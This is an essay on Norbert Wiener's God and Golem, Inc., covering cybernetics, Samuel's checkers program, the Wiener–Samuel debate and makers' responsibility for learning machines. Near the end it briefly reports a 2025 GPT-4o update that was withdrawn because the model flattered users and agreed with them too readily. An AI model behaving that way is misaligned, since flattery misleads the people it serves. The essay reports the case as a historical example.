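# Learning machines, magic and the maker's responsibility in Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc.

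## Norbert Wiener and the book of 1964

Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is a book of fewer than a hundred pages about machines that learn, machines that copy themselves, and the moral position of the people who use them. Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, his name for the study of communication and control in machines and living beings. In Jewish tradition, a golem is a humanlike figure, usually made of clay, that a learned person brings to life with sacred words or letters. Wiener called the machine the golem's modern counterpart. He argued that using automatic machines resembles using magic, and that people would be tempted to blame machines for human decisions.

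### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener's father Leo, an immigrant who taught German and Slavic languages, schooled his son largely at home by methods he had devised himself. The boy entered Tufts College at 11, graduated in mathematics at 14 and finished a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at 18. He then studied under Bertrand Russell at Cambridge and David Hilbert at Göttingen, and in 1919 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he stayed for the rest of his career. His early reputation came from his work on the mathematics of random processes, in particular Brownian motion, the irregular jitter of small particles suspended in a fluid.

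Cybernetics grew out of war work. In 1941 Wiener joined an American government project on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so gunners have to aim at where the aircraft will be, with only an imperfect record of where it has been. Wiener took up the theory of prediction and self-correcting machinery through his work on this problem. In 1943 he published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. The paper explained purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

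Feedback means using the results of an action so far to correct the rest of it. Someone adjusting a shower turns the tap, feels the water, and repeats this until the temperature is right. She doesn't need to know how the plumbing works, because she can adjust the tap each time she feels the water. If the pipe is long and the hot water arrives late, she will turn the tap too far and scald herself, which is why engineers worry about delay in feedback loops. A thermostat runs the same loop without a person, comparing the room's temperature with a set value and switching the heating on or off. Wiener's founding idea was that the same mathematics could describe both the hand on the tap and the thermostat.

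After the war, Wiener wrote for the public about what such machines would do to the people around them, and he turned down military and corporate work that he thought would make the harm more likely. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), Doug Hill writes that this stance hurt Wiener's career, finances and reputation. Hill also reports that when the historian Steve Heims asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, they typically replied that Wiener had been a great mathematician and an eccentric, and that nobody could take him seriously outside his own field.

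### From the lectures to the book

*God and Golem, Inc.* was the last in a series of works. *Cybernetics* (1948) set out the science, much of it in mathematics. It also warned that the new machines would devalue the human brain in its simpler and more routine decisions, as the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, a warning that Time's *In Man's Image* highlighted. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954) made the social case in ordinary language and included a passage on people who shift their responsibility onto a machine. In 1960 Wiener published an article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", on the danger of giving a machine a purpose that is not quite the one its users have in mind. The second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) added a chapter on self-copying machines, to which Wiener refers mathematical readers in *God and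 Golem, Inc.*

In his preface Wiener gives two reasons for returning to the subject. Unemployment caused by automatic machinery was no longer a conjecture, and cybernetics had turned from a programme into a working technique in engineering, biology and medicine. He had developed the material in a lecture course at Yale University in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. In the preface, signed in Sandwich, New Hampshire, on 30 August 1963, he insists that he has completely rewritten and reorganized the talks. The book still shows its origin in lectures, however. He calls it "this book of lectures" at one point and a number of essays at another, and he tells readers when they may skip.

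Wiener died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964. About three weeks earlier, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964) had carried a long interview with him. Religious comparisons came naturally to him even when the questions were about computers. Asked whether anyone could still halt automation, he answered that the knowledge was irreversible and likened it to what Adam and Eve acquired from the serpent. He also said that people were using computers intelligently in ten per cent of cases. *God and Golem, Inc.* appeared after his death and won the American National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion in 1965. Monoskop's *God and Golem, Inc.*, a catalogue page, lists Russian, Spanish and Romanian translations between 1966 and 1969; the Russian title means "Creator and Robot".

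### The plan

The eight chapters are numbered but untitled. After an opening chapter on method, Wiener names three points where he thinks cybernetics bears on religious questions: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machine and man.

The second chapter is about learning. Its main example is a checkers program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, and its religious counterpart is the contest between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The third and fourth chapters are about reproduction. Wiener pairs the two subjects because he regards natural selection as a kind of learning that happens over the history of a species rather than the life of an individual. He also had religious reasons for choosing them, since he thought religion was impossible without learning, and in Genesis God makes man in his own image.

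Wiener discusses ethics under the remaining topic, in the fifth and sixth chapters. The fifth covers sorcery, tales of wishes that go wrong, and the people he calls gadget worshipers, who admire machines for being free of human limits. The sixth covers artificial limbs, machine translation, medical diagnosis and the question of which tasks belong to people. Wiener says these chapters concern some of the most important moral traps awaiting his generation.

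The seventh chapter, mostly a complaint about economics, fits the three-part plan poorly. Wiener thought that economists had borrowed the mathematics of 1850 physics without the physicists' care over how quantities are measured. He argued that the rules of economic life change every ten years or so, and that steel production figures collected over a long period do not mean the same thing at the end as at the beginning. He therefore wanted engineers and biologists to test the ideas of cybernetics before anyone applied them to society. The last chapter is a single paragraph justifying the title. Wiener says that he has discussed creative activity, from God to the machine, under one heading, and that the title therefore takes no more than an author's normal liberty.

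### A method of limited comparisons

Wiener begins with an apparent obstacle to comparing God with an engineer: believers describe God as all-powerful and all-knowing, and no engineer is either. He says that knowledge, power and worship are facts of human life, which people can study without first accepting a theology. He connects knowledge with communication and power with control, both subjects of his own science, and the judging of human purposes with ethics and the side of religion that tells people how to live.

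Wiener then sets omnipotence and omniscience aside. His example is the old question whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener grants that this is a quibble, but he thinks it is the same kind of problem that mathematicians meet when they treat infinity as an ordinary number. Infinity divided by infinity stands for the limit of x/y as x and y both grow without bound, so it has no definite value unless the relation between x and y is given. The limit is 1 if y equals x and 0 if y equals x squared. Wiener thinks the religious superlatives are indefinite in the same way. In his view they are "merely loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge", and they express reverence.

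Wiener compares two limited situations. In one, a creator of great but finite power plays a game against his own creature; in the other, an inventor plays checkers against his own program. Wiener proposes to use the second to understand the first a little better. He admits that he will have to "force the religious situations somewhat into my cybernetic frame", and defends this by saying that anatomists, too, learn what they know with a knife.

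The excuse is only partly convincing. An anatomist can check a drawing against the next body, but it's hard to think of an observation that would refute a comparison between Satan and a checkers program. Wiener held economists to a stricter standard. He offers an answer in a later passage on reproduction, where he writes that rejecting an analogy without proof that it is inconsequential is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence. That is a fair rule for keeping a question open, but it cannot settle one. His arguments also rely on his comparisons to different degrees. For self-copying machines he claims what mathematicians call an existence proof, a demonstration that there is at least one way for a machine to copy itself, and that claim doesn't depend on Genesis. His comparison of automatic machines with magic depends much more on how close the likeness is.

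### What the first reviewers made of it

Early reviewers, writing for different readers, agreed that the book had less religion in it than its cover suggested. J. Michael Crichton (1964), in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a notice for the *Harvard Crimson*, found the book "both fascinating and frustrating". He thought Wiener treated religion only secondarily and leapt from idea to idea like a mountain goat between peaks. Neville Moray, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, reviewing the British edition of 1965 for the Catholic journal *New Blackfriars*, expected many readers to find Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians. He laid much of the blame on the theologians for failing to use language that other disciplines could follow, and he recommended the book highly. He also saw the handing of responsibility to machines as one of the book's central concerns.

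David Bakan (1967), writing in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, was the most searching of the three. He read the book as the work of a frightened man, a maker of powerful machines who "mumbles something about God under his breath", and compared Wiener to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped to release nuclear energy and then campaigned for peace. Bakan thought the book was more like a preface, because it introduces the problem of living with dangerous creations but goes no further. He exaggerated when he wrote that the word "God" hardly appears in the text, since the first two chapters use it often. But his underlying complaint is sound, because Wiener uses God as one term of a comparison and draws hardly any conclusions about God from it.

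Crichton also objected that nobody without advanced mathematics could follow many of the arguments, even in principle. The publisher had promised a book for "the intellectually alert public" that required no highly technical knowledge. The objection is fair for the two chapters on reproduction, where Wiener himself warns readers that the material is difficult, but much too harsh for the rest of the book.

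### Machine and learning, as Wiener defines them

Wiener's argument rests on his definitions of a machine and a message. He defines a machine as "a device for converting incoming messages into outgoing messages", setting aside the sense in which a machine, such as a steam engine, is a source of power. A message is a sequence of quantities that carry signals. These quantities may be electrical voltages or something else, and they may vary smoothly or in separate steps. The machine's output at any moment depends on its input up to that moment. If x is the input and y the output, then y(t) = F[x(s), s ≤ t], where F stands for the machine's whole way of responding.

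This definition is very broad. It covers the thermostat, the computer and the telephone amplifier, and would also cover a nervous system, because it doesn't depend on what the device is made of. The breadth is deliberate, since Wiener complains in his first chapter of the taboo on mentioning living beings and machines in the same breath. Anyone who believes that living things differ from machines because of what they are made of will say that he has defined the difference away. Biochemists who heard him talk about self-copying machines told him something close to that.

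Wiener's definition of learning builds on the same idea. He says that a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule learns if the rule itself changes in ways that tend to improve the system's result on some test of performance. A plain thermostat uses feedback but doesn't learn, because it always follows the same rule. A thermostat that recorded how long the house took to warm up, and shifted its starting time each morning until the rooms were ready at seven, would be learning by this standard. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report more plainly that a learning machine examines the results of its policy, from time to time or continuously, to find out whether changing certain quantities in that policy would help.

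This definition does not require consciousness or understanding. Wiener knew that people usually attribute learning only to living things, and often only to self-conscious ones. When he first introduced Samuel's program, he wrote cautiously that it learns "or at least appears to learn". He told the magazine that whether to call this thinking was a matter of terminology. A critic could fairly reply that he has described improvement and called it learning. But improvement is enough for the moral argument, because once a machine alters its own rule, its builder can no longer infer its later behaviour from the original rule.

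The definition does not specify where the test of performance comes from. In checkers, the rules supply it and make clear who has won. For a translation, a medical diagnosis or a war, a person has to decide what counts as doing well and put that decision into a form that a machine can apply. Wiener remarks at the end of his chapter on games that fixing a sharp test of good performance "raises many problems", and he spends much of the second half of the book on them.

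## Machines that learn and what their makers can foresee

Wiener first describes a machine that plays checkers with a fixed method for choosing its moves, and then adds a procedure for revising that method.

### How the game-player works

Wiener first sets aside games that have a complete theory. Mathematicians know the best move in every position of tic-tac-toe and of Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had shown that in principle chess and checkers are games of this kind too, but a player would have to consider every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. Nobody plays like this, and Wiener thinks a game would lose all its interest if anyone could.

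Wiener's machine uses rules of thumb, as good players do. It lists the moves that the rules allow and rates each one on features that experienced players watch, such as how many squares the machine's pieces command, how freely they can move, and how many of them it keeps. The machine multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results to get what Wiener calls the move's figure of merit, M = w₁c + w₂m + w₃p, where c, m and p are the ratings for command, mobility and pieces, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. It plays the move with the highest total, which is seldom the best possible move but lets the game continue.

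Wiener mentions two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces, 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. Suppose the machine must choose between move A, rated 3, 1 and 0 on these features, and move B, rated 2, 3 and 1.

| Weights | Move A | Move B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:3:2 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 | 20 + 9 + 2 = 31 | A |
| 9:4:4 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 | 18 + 12 + 4 = 34 | B |

Both rows use the same board and ratings but different weights. Move A scores higher whenever the weight for command is greater than the weight for pieces plus twice the weight for mobility. This is true with weights of 10:3:2, since 10 is greater than 8, but not with 9:4:4, since 9 is less than 12.

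To learn, the machine keeps a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing and goes through the record to give a figure of merit to the weights instead of the moves. Weights score well if they favour the positions common in won games over those common in lost games. The machine then resumes play with the better set. If moves like B had turned up mostly in games it won, it might shift from 10:3:2 towards 9:4:4 and start choosing B where it used to choose A.

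Wiener uses correspondence chess to explain what a learning machine is like to play against. The players know each other only through the moves they send by post, yet each soon forms a picture of the other's character. A machine with fixed weights would seem rigid, and a trick that had beaten it once would beat it every time. A learning machine's style comes partly from its opponents, so old tricks can stop working.

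In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) arranged such judgements in levels. A chess player chooses a move, a strategy for the game, and the general considerations behind that strategy. He also judges how far back past games are still a good guide, since chess theory changes. Each level requires studying a longer past than the one below. Machines with fixed weights worked at the lowest level, and engineers were beginning to build machines that worked at the next. Wiener saw no particular level at which they would have to stop, although he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

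### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel had studied machine learning in his spare time for some years when he published *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in July 1959. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Even so, he estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second.

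Wiener's sketch leaves out an important part of Samuel's program, its search through future moves. The program looked at least three moves ahead, further if captures were pending, and never beyond twenty. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a figure of merit, a weighted sum like the one Wiener describes. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. So it did follow von Neumann's procedure for a short distance, and used the figure of merit where it had to stop. Samuel usually allowed it about thirty seconds a move.

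Samuel set his checkers program to count having more pieces than the opponent as an advantage, and learning could not change this setting. If he had set it to count more pieces as a disadvantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would only have made it better at that. Samuel regarded the setting as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

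Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with their scores. A stored score already reflected a search of, say, three moves, so when the program met the same position at the end of a new three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. Samuel found that the program also needed a way to make progress toward a win. With two kings against one, almost every line of play wins eventually, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing a quick win over a slow one. He reduced the size of each score slightly for every move of distance, and the program then chose quick wins and slow defeats. After storing about 53,000 positions, it opened well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

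Wiener describes the other method, which Samuel called generalization. In this method the program kept weights instead of storing positions. Samuel gave it 38 features besides the count of pieces, and it used 16 of them at a time, replacing the least useful with others from the list. For practice he set up two versions of the player, Alpha and Beta. After each of its moves, Alpha adjusted its weights by comparing the score it had given the position one move earlier with the score its search now produced. If the newer score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to features that had counted in favour of the position and less to those that had counted against it.

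Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero in case it was stuck. Wiener simplifies here too. His machine judges its weights by games won and lost, whereas Alpha learned mostly by checking its earlier estimates against later ones. About twenty moves in an average game led to a correction, so a series of 28 games involved several hundred corrections.

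Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games against Beta and lost 12. It played very poorly at first, but some fairly good amateurs who tried the machine later agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". The learning was erratic, and at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point. In early trials Samuel also saw oscillations, which he compared to those that long delays cause in a feedback loop. Bad play by opponents often misled the program. After Samuel modified the program, Alpha won 18 games in a new series, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during some of the tests.

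These scores show how Alpha did against Beta, so they are weak evidence of how well it would do against people. Samuel's boldest claim, made in his abstract, is that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. It needs only 8 or 10 hours of play, the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features whose weights and signs it is not given. The generalizing program also had odd gaps in its play. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner of the board.

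### What Samuel had not foreseen

Wiener emphasizes the programmer's defeat. By his account, the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period after a day or so of training. Samuel, by his own admission no expert, learned to beat it again with some instruction and practice. Wiener considers the objection that the designer must have built all this unexpected intelligence into the machine. He accepts it "in one sense" but denies that Samuel explicitly foresaw every new habit the machine developed. If Samuel had, Wiener argues, he could easily have beaten it.

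The conclusion is right, but this argument for it is poor. Samuel's loss to his machine does not show that it had acquired habits he had not expected. A programmer can understand every line of a program that multiplies large numbers and still lose every multiplication contest to it. Samuel's machine could search many moves ahead in thirty seconds, which might have been enough to beat a casual player without any learning.

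Samuel's own results are better evidence. In the second series, 13 or 14 games showed that many of the program's features had started with the wrong sign, so that it had been counting drawbacks as advantages or the reverse. Samuel had not known the right signs in advance, which was one reason he built a program that could find them. He also admitted that he had tried and failed to define some concepts used by checkers experts, and that he had found some useful features more or less by accident.

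Samuel could misjudge the program even after a game was over. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM promoted as one of the country's best. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces the game with Samuel's notes and later comments by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Samuel called one of the program's late moves a masterstroke that made victory certain. Schaeffer found that the move was a terrible blunder that would have let Nealey draw if he had seen the reply.

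Wiener makes a more careful claim in the 1960 article. He grants that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but worries that this understanding may come too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before the brakes can help, and a fast machine may likewise finish its task before anyone understands how it did so. The power to intervene is not enough without this understanding. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no report of where his limbs are. He concludes that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines' performance. The problem is easy to miss in checkers, because no one came to harm in the decades before Schaeffer corrected Samuel's note.

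### The game between creator and creature

The religious half of Wiener's chapter also depends on what a maker can foresee. God and the Devil contend for the soul of one man in the Book of Job, and for the souls of mankind in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, the Devil is one of God's creatures. Denying this would mean accepting two independent powers, one good and one evil, as the Manicheans did. So in both books God is playing against something he has made.

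Wiener thinks a contest between God and the Devil makes no sense if God is all-powerful and all-knowing. Only a fool would enter it, and tradition makes the Devil a master of subtlety. An all-knowing God would also find checkers as trivial as tic-tac-toe, since he would see every game through to its end. A God who has to defend his throne with thunderbolts is very strong but not omnipotent, and he might have lost it to Satan. Wiener concludes that God must be able to lose the conflict for it to be real.

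It is hard to see how even a limited creator could play a significant game against his creature, since the creature seems to derive all its powers from him. Wiener finds an answer in the case of Samuel, whose own program beat him.

The example shows that a limited maker can have a real contest with what he has made. It doesn't show that God is limited, and both of the texts Wiener uses suggest otherwise. In Job, Satan has to ask God's permission at each step, and God limits the harm he may do. Milton's God foresees the fall of mankind but denies that it is his fault, because he made human beings free to stand or fall. An engineer whose machine goes wrong may be able to say truthfully that he did not know it would. But he cannot use the excuse Milton gives God unless the machine has a will of its own, and Samuel was sure that no machine had one.

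### Samuel's refutation

Wiener sometimes wrote as if learning machines might escape their makers' control. In a 1949 article quoted by Vice, he wrote that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of "possible defiance", and he compared such machines to a genie that will not go back into its bottle. In 1960, with Samuel's program as his chief evidence, he wrote that learning machines went beyond some of their designers' limitations and were no longer completely under their makers' control.

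Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Any intentions it may seem to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He concluded that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

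Wiener had described this attitude in the article Samuel was answering. He said people often argued that machines could not be original because nothing could come out that had not gone in, and he rejected this view entirely. The two men meant different things by it. Samuel was right if it means that the program and its inputs fully determine what a working machine does, and Wiener could accept this without giving up his argument. But Samuel's own experiments refute the claim that the programmer knows what will come out.

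His phrase about subsidiary intentions doesn't rule out a program surprising its maker. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry has, in a sense, accepted every theorem that follows from them, but many of those theorems may still astonish him. In the same way, Samuel gave his program a goal and a rule for adjusting weights, but had to run it to find out which weights it would reach. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964), an article for *Fortune*, has the same ambiguity. It described a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it", which is true but doesn't tell anyone what those consequences will be.

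The dilemma about the will is harder to assess, because Wiener partly accepted one side of it. He thought that the machine's way of learning checkers was no different in principle from a person's, and that a human player's intelligence and imagination also limit his choices. But he did not need to settle whether people have free will, because his point about understanding a machine in time applies even if they do and machines do not.

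Samuel remained an optimist. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he expected it to reduce technological unemployment. He wrote about Wiener again in March 1981, in comments for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. In a covering letter, Samuel (1981) wrote that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so strongly and still write a satisfactory review. In one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised a 1952 paper of Wiener's as level-headed but thought Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He was milder in comments he drafted in 1984 on some of Wiener's writings from the early 1950s. There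 he wrote that some of the concerns had been unnecessary, or that perhaps Wiener's "timely warnings" had prevented the trouble.

Samuel and Wiener had once agreed on a good deal. In a passage that Samuel quotes from the 1952 paper, Wiener wrote that the machine was dangerous as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because it had an independent will or purpose. In a draft, Samuel called this conclusion still valid.

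### Two routes to the maker's responsibility

Samuel's and Wiener's views support different reasons for holding the maker responsible, though neither man worked out a theory of responsibility in this exchange. In Samuel's view, a machine adds nothing of its own and its purposes are human purposes, so only people can be responsible when it does harm. Wiener's view is that a learning machine does add something its maker has not foreseen, and that the maker is still responsible for it.

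Samuel's simple reasoning leaves no room for blaming the computer, but it is less helpful in deciding which people are responsible. He wrote as if everything came from the programmer, but his own machine learned from its opponents and picked up bad lessons from their mistakes. Much of a learning machine's behaviour may come from the people who deploy it and the users who act through it. A maker could also use Samuel's argument to excuse himself. If nothing comes out of the machine that he did not put in, and he put in nothing harmful, he can say that any harm must be a malfunction or somebody else's doing.

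People do not normally blame someone for what he could not have foreseen, so Wiener has to explain why a maker's ignorance is not an excuse. The best reply available to him is that a maker can know that a machine will develop unexpected habits without knowing which ones. Someone who lets a dog off its lead beside a busy road can't predict which way it will run, but he is to blame if it causes an accident, because he knew enough to keep hold of it. Similarly, a maker who sets a machine to change its own rules, and lets it work faster than anyone can follow, has chosen to take that risk.

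I could judge the dog's owner without seeing the dog's path, and the same holds for the maker, but the comparison has limits. It makes the maker answerable for a careless decision, not for intending the harm, and how careless the decision was depends on what he could have learned beforehand and what was at stake. A checkers program does not need close supervision, but a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war, which Wiener also considers, does. The comparison also does not help where a maker took every reasonable care and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Some later philosophers argue that learning machines produce a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning that no human can fairly be blamed. Still, Wiener's reasoning has an advantage over Samuel's because it does not weaken as makers specify less of a machine's behaviour by hand.

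### The later record of game-playing machines

Wiener's chess-playing friends expected machines to reach master class within 10 to 25 years, and they thought people would then lose interest in the game. They were right about the timing, since a Bell Laboratories machine called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983, 23 years after Wiener's article. But players still fill tournaments, long after the best programs became unbeatable. Belle does little to support Wiener's views on learning, because its strength came mainly from special circuits that searched moves very fast.

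Samuel's checkers program had a better reputation than it deserved. Wiener thought it might soon approach master level and wrote that it might almost be said to have destroyed the interest of the game already. After losing to the program in 1962, Nealey won a rematch by post with one win and five draws. According to the University of Alberta, the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship in 1966 and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that it still could not outplay masters, although he had by then replaced the weighted sum with a method he thought much superior. The belief that he had solved checkers persisted. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding agency in 1992 why it had turned down his checkers research, an official first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty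 years earlier.

Schaeffer's group solved checkers in 2007 by showing that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They can guarantee that their program will never lose when it plays from the opening position, even though they can't say which moves it will play. Neither Wiener nor Samuel had this kind of foresight about the machine of 1959, and a maker who has it doesn't need to follow the machine's reasoning step by step. But it depends on a complete theory of the game, and Wiener had pointed out that war and business have none.

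Other programs have done without the features that Samuel had to supply. He wanted his program to invent its own, but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human advice on what makes a position good. It began with random moves and, by playing against itself, learned to evaluate positions well enough to beat the strongest existing programs. This partly supports Wiener, since the designers had not put in any of its judgements about mobility or the value of a piece. Samuel was also partly right, because the designers had decided what counted as winning, and even AlphaZero's strange-looking moves served that goal.

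Outside games, makers have to choose the test of performance themselves, and a machine can surprise them with much more than a move. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it a few days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that a small group of users had seemed to like the new version, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. One case cannot show how often developers are wrong about their models, but this one fits Wiener's account better than Samuel's, because OpenAI had not intended the flattery or foreseen how far it would go, and it treated the failure as its own.

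## Machines that copy themselves

In his third and fourth chapters, Wiener moves from machines that change their own rules to machines that pass their rules on to other machines. He describes one way a machine could do this but doesn't claim it is the only way, and he denies that living things use it.

### The operative image

To decide what would count as the image of a machine, Wiener first distinguishes pictorial images, which look like their originals, from operative images, which do what their originals do, whether or not they look like them. His first example is Galatea, the statue Pygmalion made in the likeness of his ideal woman. Galatea was a pictorial image until the gods brought her to life, which made her an operative one. The example is a little loose because the ideal woman never existed, so she never did anything for Galatea to copy.

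His other examples come from the workshop. A copying lathe can follow a model gunstock and cut another of the same shape. The copy works only because a gunstock's job is so simple that the right shape is enough. An electric circuit may have a more complicated job, but a printing press using metallic ink can print an image of it that works as the circuit.

In both cases the copy gets its function from its likeness to the original. Wiener wants to separate likeness in action from likeness in appearance, and he thinks the first goes much deeper. A calculator app on a phone is an operative image of a desk calculator because it does the same job, although it has no physical keys and its circuits are quite different. Wiener's method can make operative images even when nobody can look inside the original.

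### The copying procedure

Suppose an engineer has a sealed electrical device that turns an incoming signal into an outgoing one. Wiener calls it a black box because its inner structure is unknown. The engineer also has a bank of white boxes, devices of known structure that he has built. He wants to add their outputs in proportions that make the total match the black box's output for any input.

Wiener tests the black box with random noise because the box is nonlinear. Pure tones would be enough to test a linear device, in which adding two inputs adds their outputs. Each tone would come out at the same frequency, and the changes in its strength and timing would describe the device completely. A nonlinear device turns a pure tone into a mixture of frequencies, so this test fails. Random noise, given enough time, will come close to any signal. Manufacturers already sold generators that produced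 noise from the shot effect, the irregular arrival of individual electrons in an electric current.

The engineer feeds the same noise to the black box and to one of the white boxes. A multiplier takes the product of their outputs at each moment, and another circuit averages the product over time. The average is large if the outputs tend to rise and fall together, and near zero if they are unrelated, because the positive and negative products cancel. The engineer repeats this for every white box, scales each box's output by its average, and adds the results.

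In symbols, let y be the black box's output and φₙ the output of white box n. The copy is the sum

y = a₀φ₀ + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The white boxes must be orthonormal under the noise. This means that the average of φₘφₙ is 0 for any two different boxes, and the average of φₙ² is 1 for each box. Multiplying both sides of the equation by φₙ and averaging therefore removes every term except one, and leaves

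aₙ = average of y·φₙ.

Strictly, this is an average over every noise signal the generator could have produced, which would take an endless series of separate experiments. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1961) explains why a single long experiment is enough. Shot noise is ergodic, meaning that the average over time equals the average over all possible inputs, except in cases whose total probability is zero. Separate stretches of the noise are independent and have the same statistical character, so an hour of noise works like a great many short experiments in a row, just as rolling one die six thousand times gives much the same average as rolling six thousand dice once. A generator that settled at random on a loud or a soft hiss when switched on, and then never changed, would lack this property, because one long run would give no information about the other setting.

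Wiener uses the averages to set a row of potentiometers (adjustable resistors, like the volume control on a radio) automatically, so that the bank of white boxes adjusts itself until it behaves like the black box.

Noise carries so little information of its own that Wiener regards the resulting output as a message about the machine. A machine can generate such a message, which can then generate another machine. He recalls the joke that a hen is an egg's way of making another egg. He also mentions his old idea that one could conceivably send a human being over a telegraph line, and admits that the difficulties are far beyond him.

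### A worked example

In a simple example, a black box's output depends only on the present value of its input, u, according to the formula y = 3u + 2u², which the engineer doesn't know. The noise gives u a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the averages of u, u², u³ and u⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The suitable white boxes are the normalized Hermite polynomials, a family of functions that are orthonormal under this noise.

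| White box | Output | Average of its product with y |
|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | 1 | 2 |
| φ₁ | u | 3 |
| φ₂ | (u² − 1)/√2 | 2√2, or about 2.83 |

For the last row, the odd powers average to zero, leaving (2·3 − 2·1)/√2 = 4/√2 = 2√2. With these settings, the white boxes produce 2 + 3u + 2(u² − 1), which simplifies to 3u + 2u², the black box's formula.

The odd-looking third box is necessary. If the engineer had used plain u² instead, his three averages would have been 2, 3 and 6, and he would have built 2 + 3u + 6u². The constant and u² overlap because the average of u² is not zero, so the average measured for each would include part of the other's contribution. Subtracting 1 removes the overlap, and dividing by √2 makes the mean square of the box's output equal to 1.

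The coefficients also show how much accuracy a smaller bank would lose. The mean square of y is 21, the sum of 2², 3² and (2√2)². Without the third box, the copy would be 2 + 3u, with a mean square error of (2√2)², or 8. Wiener points out that, by this measure of error, a partial sum is always the best copy its boxes can produce.

In practice the averages would not be exact. With 10,000 independent readings, the typical error in the coefficient 3 would be about 0.09.

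### The cost and the limits

A real black box responds to past as well as present input. Wiener therefore needs a bank of filters that reduces the past to a list of numbers, the Laguerre coefficients, each a differently weighted total of earlier input. *Cybernetic artificial intelligence* (Liu, 2023) reconstructs in modern notation the design that Wiener called "quite as specific and quite as complicated as it sounds". When the input is suitable noise, the coefficients behave like independent copies of u, and each white box multiplies together Hermite polynomials of one or more of them.

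The number of white boxes grows quickly. With k coefficients and terms up to degree d, the engineer needs (k + d)!/(k! d!) of them. Three coefficients and degree 2 require only 10. Ten coefficients require 286 boxes up to degree 3 and 3,003 up to degree 5, and the engineer must find a separate average for each. The boxes also need good electrical multipliers, which were expensive and hard to make. Wiener was eagerly awaiting details of one by the engineer Dennis Gabor, who claimed that it worked up to about 1,000 cycles a second. Wiener answered worries about cost by saying that expense matters less than possibility, which is fair if he only wants to prove that machines can copy themselves.

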